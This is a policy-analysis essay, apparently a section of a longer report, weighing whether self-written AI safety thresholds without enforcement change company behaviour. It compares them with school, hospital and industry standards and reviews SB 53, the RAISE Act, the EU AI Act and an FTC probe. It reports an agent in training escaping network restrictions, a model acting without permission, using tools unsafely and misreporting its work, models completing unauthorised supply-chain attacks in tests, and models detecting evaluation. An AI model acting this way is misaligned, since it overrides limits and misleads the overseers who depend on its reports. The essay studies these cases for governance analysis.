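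On 20 September an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. The alert met the 30-minute aim. If staff classed it as a likely violation of a critical boundary, the decision to stop apparently took far longer than the rule allowed.

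This is close to a standard without sanctions or support, since OpenAI set the limit for itself and no outsider could penalise it for taking longer. OpenAI responded to the failure by pausing training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, cutting training off from the internet and having teams of agents try to break out of the new environment. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. None of these steps depended on a capability threshold. The 35-second limit that OpenAI announced in November applies after someone has ordered a model to stop, so it would not shorten a long delay in giving the order.

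### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence about capability thresholds, although it looks like strong evidence that a company will restrain itself. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

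That standard concerned the model's behaviour, not its dangerous abilities. The framework does not specify how often a model may exceed its instructions before OpenAI must withhold it. OpenAI apparently held back a major product because it failed an internal standard, which suggests the company might also have restricted Astra even if there had been no Critical threshold.

Customers would also have had reason to avoid GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that asks an agent to update a spreadsheet doesn't want it to open accounts with outside services and then misreport what it did. But OpenAI had some reason to release the model, because it was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI intends to keep refining the underlying model, so the decision only delayed this work.

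OpenAI meanwhile found new uses for the Astra model it had already released. The change log in its safety report on the model (OpenAI, 2026) records that "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, were added on 29 September. That was a day after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and training of its most capable models was still on hold. Companies may find it easier to delay a future product than to restrict one that customers already use.

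### When the company marks its own test

OpenAI had released the first Astra partly because it judged the model more obedient than GPT-5.6 Sol. One OpenAI test, based on the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, gave models very hard hacking tasks and recorded whether they attacked the surrounding computer systems instead. Sol tried to attack those systems 56% of the time, and Astra never tried.

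The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got the opposite ranking from a different test. It gave the models simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often they completed an unauthorised *supply-chain attack*, which means planting malicious code in software that others rely on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. In some tests Astra continued even after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds.

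Neither test used OpenAI's normal safeguards, so the results do not measure how often customers would see such behaviour. Astra may also have identified AISI's targets as simulated and therefore classed the attacks as harmless. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden shortcut and still take another. OpenAI had good reason to test for a repeat of the July breach, but such a breach may also have been the kind of failure it had worked hardest to prevent.

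If OpenAI had published only its own result, readers would have concluded that Astra was the safer model on this point. The disagreement matters for thresholds because OpenAI's rule depends on whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A company can choose a reasonable test, report the result accurately and still reach a conclusion that another reasonable test would contradict.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), but OpenAI says the team remains.

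### Anthropic's pauses without a cyber threshold

Anthropic suspended some training and outside cybersecurity tests after incidents of its own. Its safety policy had no cybersecurity threshold at the time, so the suspension was not a response to one. The incidents, the publicity and concern about legal consequences could explain it instead.

This is the closest thing to a comparison between a company with a relevant threshold and one without. Both companies held back work after their models had caused incidents, which suggests that a breach is enough to cause a temporary pause. The comparison cannot show that OpenAI's threshold had no effect, because the companies differ in many ways and their incidents also differed. In addition to its response to the breach, OpenAI imposed the extra rules for Astra, which it tied to the threshold.

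Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company told the news site TechCrunch that it decided this independently of any security incidents. If so, the delay may show caution that did not depend on bad publicity, but Anthropic did not connect the delay to a threshold in that statement.

### What the companies would have done anyway

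To measure the effect of thresholds, researchers would need to know what OpenAI and Anthropic would have done without them. The methods that worked for schools and hospitals are hard to apply here. Researchers could compare companies that have published frameworks with those that have not, but most of the companies known for the most advanced models have published one. They could also compare models just above and just below a threshold, but there are few such models, and the company itself decides which side each one falls on, whereas a school close to a cut-off in North Carolina could not choose its own score.

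The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Companies tend to announce a pause, but have little reason to announce that they interpreted a threshold narrowly and carried on. If ten models approach a threshold and the companies act on five but publicise only those five, outsiders will see a perfect record when the true rate is 50%. The 2026 evidence covers two companies over a few months, and other developers may have faced similar decisions without reporting them.

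Internal company records could help show whether thresholds changed behaviour. If OpenAI published the release date it had planned for Astra before the early August tests, outsiders could estimate the delay. OpenAI now prepares *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use. If it kept drafts from before and after a threshold result, an auditor could see which safeguards OpenAI had added because of the result.

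## How far the evidence applies to AI thresholds

AI companies' own record is too short to show what thresholds achieve, so a forecast has to draw on the longer record of schools, hospitals and other industries. The inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Standards without sanctions or support had certain effects on schools, hospitals and firms.
2. AI companies resemble those organisations in the ways that produced the effects.
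3. Therefore thresholds without enforcement should have similar effects on AI companies.

The evidence for premise 1 is mixed. Standards alone worked best where the result was easy to achieve and count, as with the number of women on British boards, or where somebody with power over the unit read its results. In other cases, researchers often found little effect or could not isolate one.

Premise 2 requires the cases to be alike only in features that affect how people respond to a standard. The five most important are who sets the standard, how many units it covers, how reliably anyone can measure the result, who sees a failure, and how bad a failure is. The natural comparison is a school target like Brazil's, which a ministry sets and publishes without attaching a penalty. A school target works if results improve, while an AI threshold works if the company applies adequate safeguards in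 time.

### Who writes the standard, and how many it covers

AI companies write their own thresholds, even under California's law. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds, but the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

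An AI threshold is less likely to work than a school target. People may be embarrassed to break a rule they wrote, but this only helps with what they chose to promise. Suppose adequate safeguards would cost 12, and a company that values keeping its word at 5 promises safeguards costing 4. It will keep its promise, because 4 is less than 5, but it will spend only a third of what adequate safeguards require.

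The number of units has a less obvious effect. Brazil scores tens of thousands of schools. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites public estimates from May 2026 that only three models exceed that threshold. Companies seldom disclose how much computing they use for training, so the true number is probably higher, but it is still far smaller than the number of schools.

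There are too few companies to rank one against dozens of similar ones, or to tell from the spread of results whether a threshold is demanding. But journalists and officials can follow each company closely, which they cannot do for each school. A large developer also bears more of the damage that its own accident does to the industry's reputation. Having so few companies therefore probably makes a threshold somewhat more likely to influence a company, but makes it much harder for researchers to find out whether it has.

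### Measuring danger, and seeing a failure

A school's average on a common exam is a noisy measure of learning, but tests of a model's dangerous abilities are even less reliable. Testers have to estimate what a skilled attacker could do with the model, perhaps with tools the testers have not tried. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Considering measurement alone, an AI threshold is less likely to work than a school target.

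Lawmakers have partly avoided this difficulty by measuring computing power instead, which a developer can count. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. European law applies its heaviest duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it allows for this risk by letting officials designate smaller models too.

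Outsiders are also less likely to see a failure to meet an AI threshold, because usually only a company's own staff know whether its safeguards are weak. Victims can expose a failure, but only once the harm has begun. In the Hugging Face breach, the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, stressed, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*.

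Outsiders can more easily spot a missing document. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on the danger of losing control of a model.

SB 53 is meant to make failures visible to more people. It protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general. Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

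But the definition of an incident is narrow. Under the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a computer break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage would normally count only if the model deceived its developer to get round its controls. Even then, the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

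The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so they add little publicity. They could still be useful, since Tanzanian schools responded to rankings that few parents saw because district officers read them. But those officers had authority over the schools' staff and money. California's emergency office has no such authority over OpenAI, though it can pass reports to other agencies.

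Customers are a doubtful substitute for such an official. They would probably leave a company whose model damaged their own systems, but they have less reason to leave one whose model attacks someone else's.

### When one failure is too many

A school that misses its target by a tenth of a point does a little harm and gets another score two years later, whereas a company that releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards may cause no harm or may contribute to a disaster within days. SB 53 covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

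A company has a stronger reason to prevent such a disaster than a school has to reach its target. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, seems to have reduced accidents more than pollution, perhaps because firms bear much of the cost of their own accidents. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage, and its developer is worth $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million. The developer therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $100 million on prevention, even though spending $1 billion could be worthwhile for everyone else.

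Severity also changes what counts as success. If a target improves a third of schools, their pupils benefit whatever the other schools do. With AI, the least careful developer may determine the outcome. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of applying their promised safeguards, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If their tests also miss one dangerous model in ten, each developer's chance of success falls to 81%, and the chance that all five succeed falls to about 35%. So a threshold could change companies' behaviour more than a target changes schools' and still protect people much less than they need.

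Failure may not always be sudden. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and strengthened its safeguards afterwards. If small failures usually come before large ones, companies can learn from the small ones, as schools learn from a bad year. But nobody knows whether the first serious failure of a more capable model would be small enough to learn from.

Premise 2 is therefore weak for schools and hospitals but stronger for voluntary industry programmes, where firms, like AI companies, wrote their own standards and judged their own results. Those programmes suggest that AI companies will publish frameworks and take precautions that protect themselves, but will do less where safeguards are expensive and mainly benefit outsiders. The comparison has become less exact because several governments have begun to attach penalties to AI companies' commitments.

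### What regulators can now penalise

| Law or power | What it attaches to | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Breaking one's own framework, missing or false documents, unreported incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Missing reports and false statements | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A framework, incident reports and compulsory outside evaluation | Enacted |
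| EU AI Act | Duties to evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents and protect systems | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive practices | Investigation open |

La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* confirms the date for SB 53. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. Only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must follow their own frameworks. A developer just above that threshold takes in about $19 million every two weeks. If delaying a model for two weeks cost it a tenth of that, or $1.9 million, avoiding a $1 million fine would not justify the delay, even if the fine were certain. Fines for several violations, or the embarrassment of a lawsuit, might make the delay worthwhile.

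The law could also make frameworks vaguer. A company that promises to stop a dangerous training run within 30 minutes breaks the law if it takes 40, so it may prefer to promise to "respond promptly", which is much harder to sue over. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the company may still choose the weaker promise if it explains why.

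New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and lost its whistleblower protections before becoming law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the date the act takes effect.

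Illinois went further than California or New York by requiring outside evaluators. According to CSIS, earlier versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act included this requirement, but legislators removed it before the bills became law. Outside evaluation addresses the problem of companies judging their own results. Whether it changes behaviour will depend on what the evaluators check. Outside audits had no detectable effect on Responsible Care firms, whose auditors certified procedures rather than results.

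The EU can impose much larger fines. Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The fines are for breaching duties in the Act, so a company cannot escape them by deleting a promise from its own framework. But the duties are broadly worded, and the details are in a voluntary code of practice.

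The FTC can act without a law on AI. Its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic concerns unfair and deceptive practices, which can include misleading the public about what a product can do, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October the commission subpoenaed both companies for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

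Deception law could make a voluntary threshold more binding, because a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may have misled its customers. But the law penalises only the false statement, so a company can comply by claiming less, without reducing the danger. Under its general powers, the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can order the company to stop and seek fines if the company disobeys.

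None of the American cases had produced a reported penalty by mid-November 2026. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over harm to children and other vulnerable users. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the states also wanted to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI could ensure they were aligned with human values.

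California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Bonta's office describes the risk from OpenAI's testing as a public nuisance and cites a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Claims of this kind existed long before SB 53 and do not depend on what a company wrote in its framework. No court has yet decided whether this one succeeds. On 1 October, while Bonta was still investigating, OpenAI told CBS News that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

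The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration wants Congress to override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A company deciding how much to spend on compliance therefore has to guess whether these penalties will survive.

### What help exists

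Governments give AI developers less help than some gave failing schools, and most of that help is testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release. A presidential order in June 2026 added a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models, and its result for Astra contradicted the impression given by one of OpenAI's own tests.

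Testing helps a company discover a danger but does not remove it. Similarly, the school ratings in Madhya Pradesh identified weaknesses accurately but did not change lessons. Testing may have more effect by putting pressure on companies, because officials can use what they learn from it. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, which shows that it can restrict a model without passing a law on AI.

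Help with security could matter more. A company may be unable to protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence agency however hard it tries, and governments have experience of defending against such attacks. CSIS describes the cybersecurity recommendations in America's July 2025 AI Action Plan as aimed at government uses of AI. They are not a programme to help developers guard their weights.

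Shared safety research is the best form of help for a problem that no company has solved. If nobody knows how to build an adequate safeguard, penalties cannot produce one, just as New Zealand's builders could not have learned from fines which walls would leak. Suppose a $10 million research project would save each of five developers $3 million on safeguards. It would save them $15 million in total, but no developer would fund it alone. Sharing the results with every developer also avoids rewarding those that fail.

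Some of this support exists on a small scale. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical guidance for its members and others, and the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly. The Action Plan calls for investment in controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, but CSIS found few concrete details of how the government would do this. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research on safe AI, among other things, but the provisions for planning it take effect only if the state provides money.

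### The case for starting with voluntary thresholds

One argument for letting companies write the first rules is that governments do not yet know enough to write good ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes this as an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report proposes letting companies design their own safeguards, making them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the power to verify it.

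John Bailey similarly argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

New York's RAISE Act shows how quickly a detailed rule can become outdated. An early version had a special category for "distilled" models, which developers train on the outputs of larger ones. Legislators probably added it because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap but capable Chinese model released in January 2025. But developers might find other ways to make small models powerful, and the rule would not have covered those models. The final text omits the category.

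Critics can reply that governments learn little from promises nobody checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that even the California law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The law relies on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and her co-authors accept part of this, since they want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. The argument in their report and Bailey's supports letting companies write the rules first, but not leaving those rules unenforced, and neither report defends a threshold with no legal backing.

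The other argument is that a voluntary text gives legislators something to adopt, which has already happened. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, other companies promised at Seoul in 2024 to do the same, and California's SB 53 made frameworks compulsory for large developers from 2026. In the bill's findings, the legislature said that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. CSIS compared state bills and found that those closest to industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. One that failed, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

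However, a law may copy the weaknesses of the voluntary commitments it is based on. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. If so, the law requires little more of the leading companies. It can still be useful where safety depends on the least careful developer, because it extends the leading companies' practices to companies that had promised less. But it still lets each company choose its own thresholds, and this freedom weakens the thresholds more than anything else.

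### False reassurance and delay

Opponents of voluntary thresholds fear that the public will mistake a published framework for protection. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU's code of practice, objects to companies that "grade their own homework". He wants outside evaluation, which the code requires unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts.

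Binding laws can also give people false reassurance. Newsom used the phrase "a false sense of security" about SB 1047, a binding bill, because it concentrated on the largest models. He objected to what the bill covered, not to a lack of penalties. A defender of voluntary thresholds could add that they did not falsely reassure officials for long. After the incidents of summer 2026, Bonta and attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI models. But they did so after a serious breach, and their appeal does not show whether officials would have acted earlier without the companies' assurances.

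The charge that voluntary promises delay binding rules is harder to test. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that when six companies signed the White House accord, the administration was rejecting calls for broad legislation in favour of what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". The accord gave the administration an alternative it could cite. But the administration had opposed regulation long before the companies signed, so the accord may have resulted from that policy rather than caused the delay.

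The administration's defenders also argue against hurrying. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, warns that large companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. He and Trump prefer to enforce existing laws. That would avoid rules written to suit the largest companies, but lawsuits usually come after the harm has happened, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

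Voluntary commitments did not prevent state legislation. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws within about two years of the Seoul summit. Those laws are milder than SB 1047, and the companies' frameworks may have helped make the milder version acceptable. Nobody knows whether legislators would have passed something stricter, or nothing, without the frameworks.

A federal law could still bring the delay that critics fear. If Congress adopted California's approach nationwide and overrode state laws, it would make frameworks compulsory in states that now have no such rule, but it could also remove Illinois's compulsory outside evaluation and stop other states from trying stricter rules. The European carmakers' voluntary CO2 agreement lasted about nine years before the Commission announced that it would propose a law, and the carmakers' target at least had a deadline. The White House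 accord sets no date for a binding law and specifies no failure that would lead to one.
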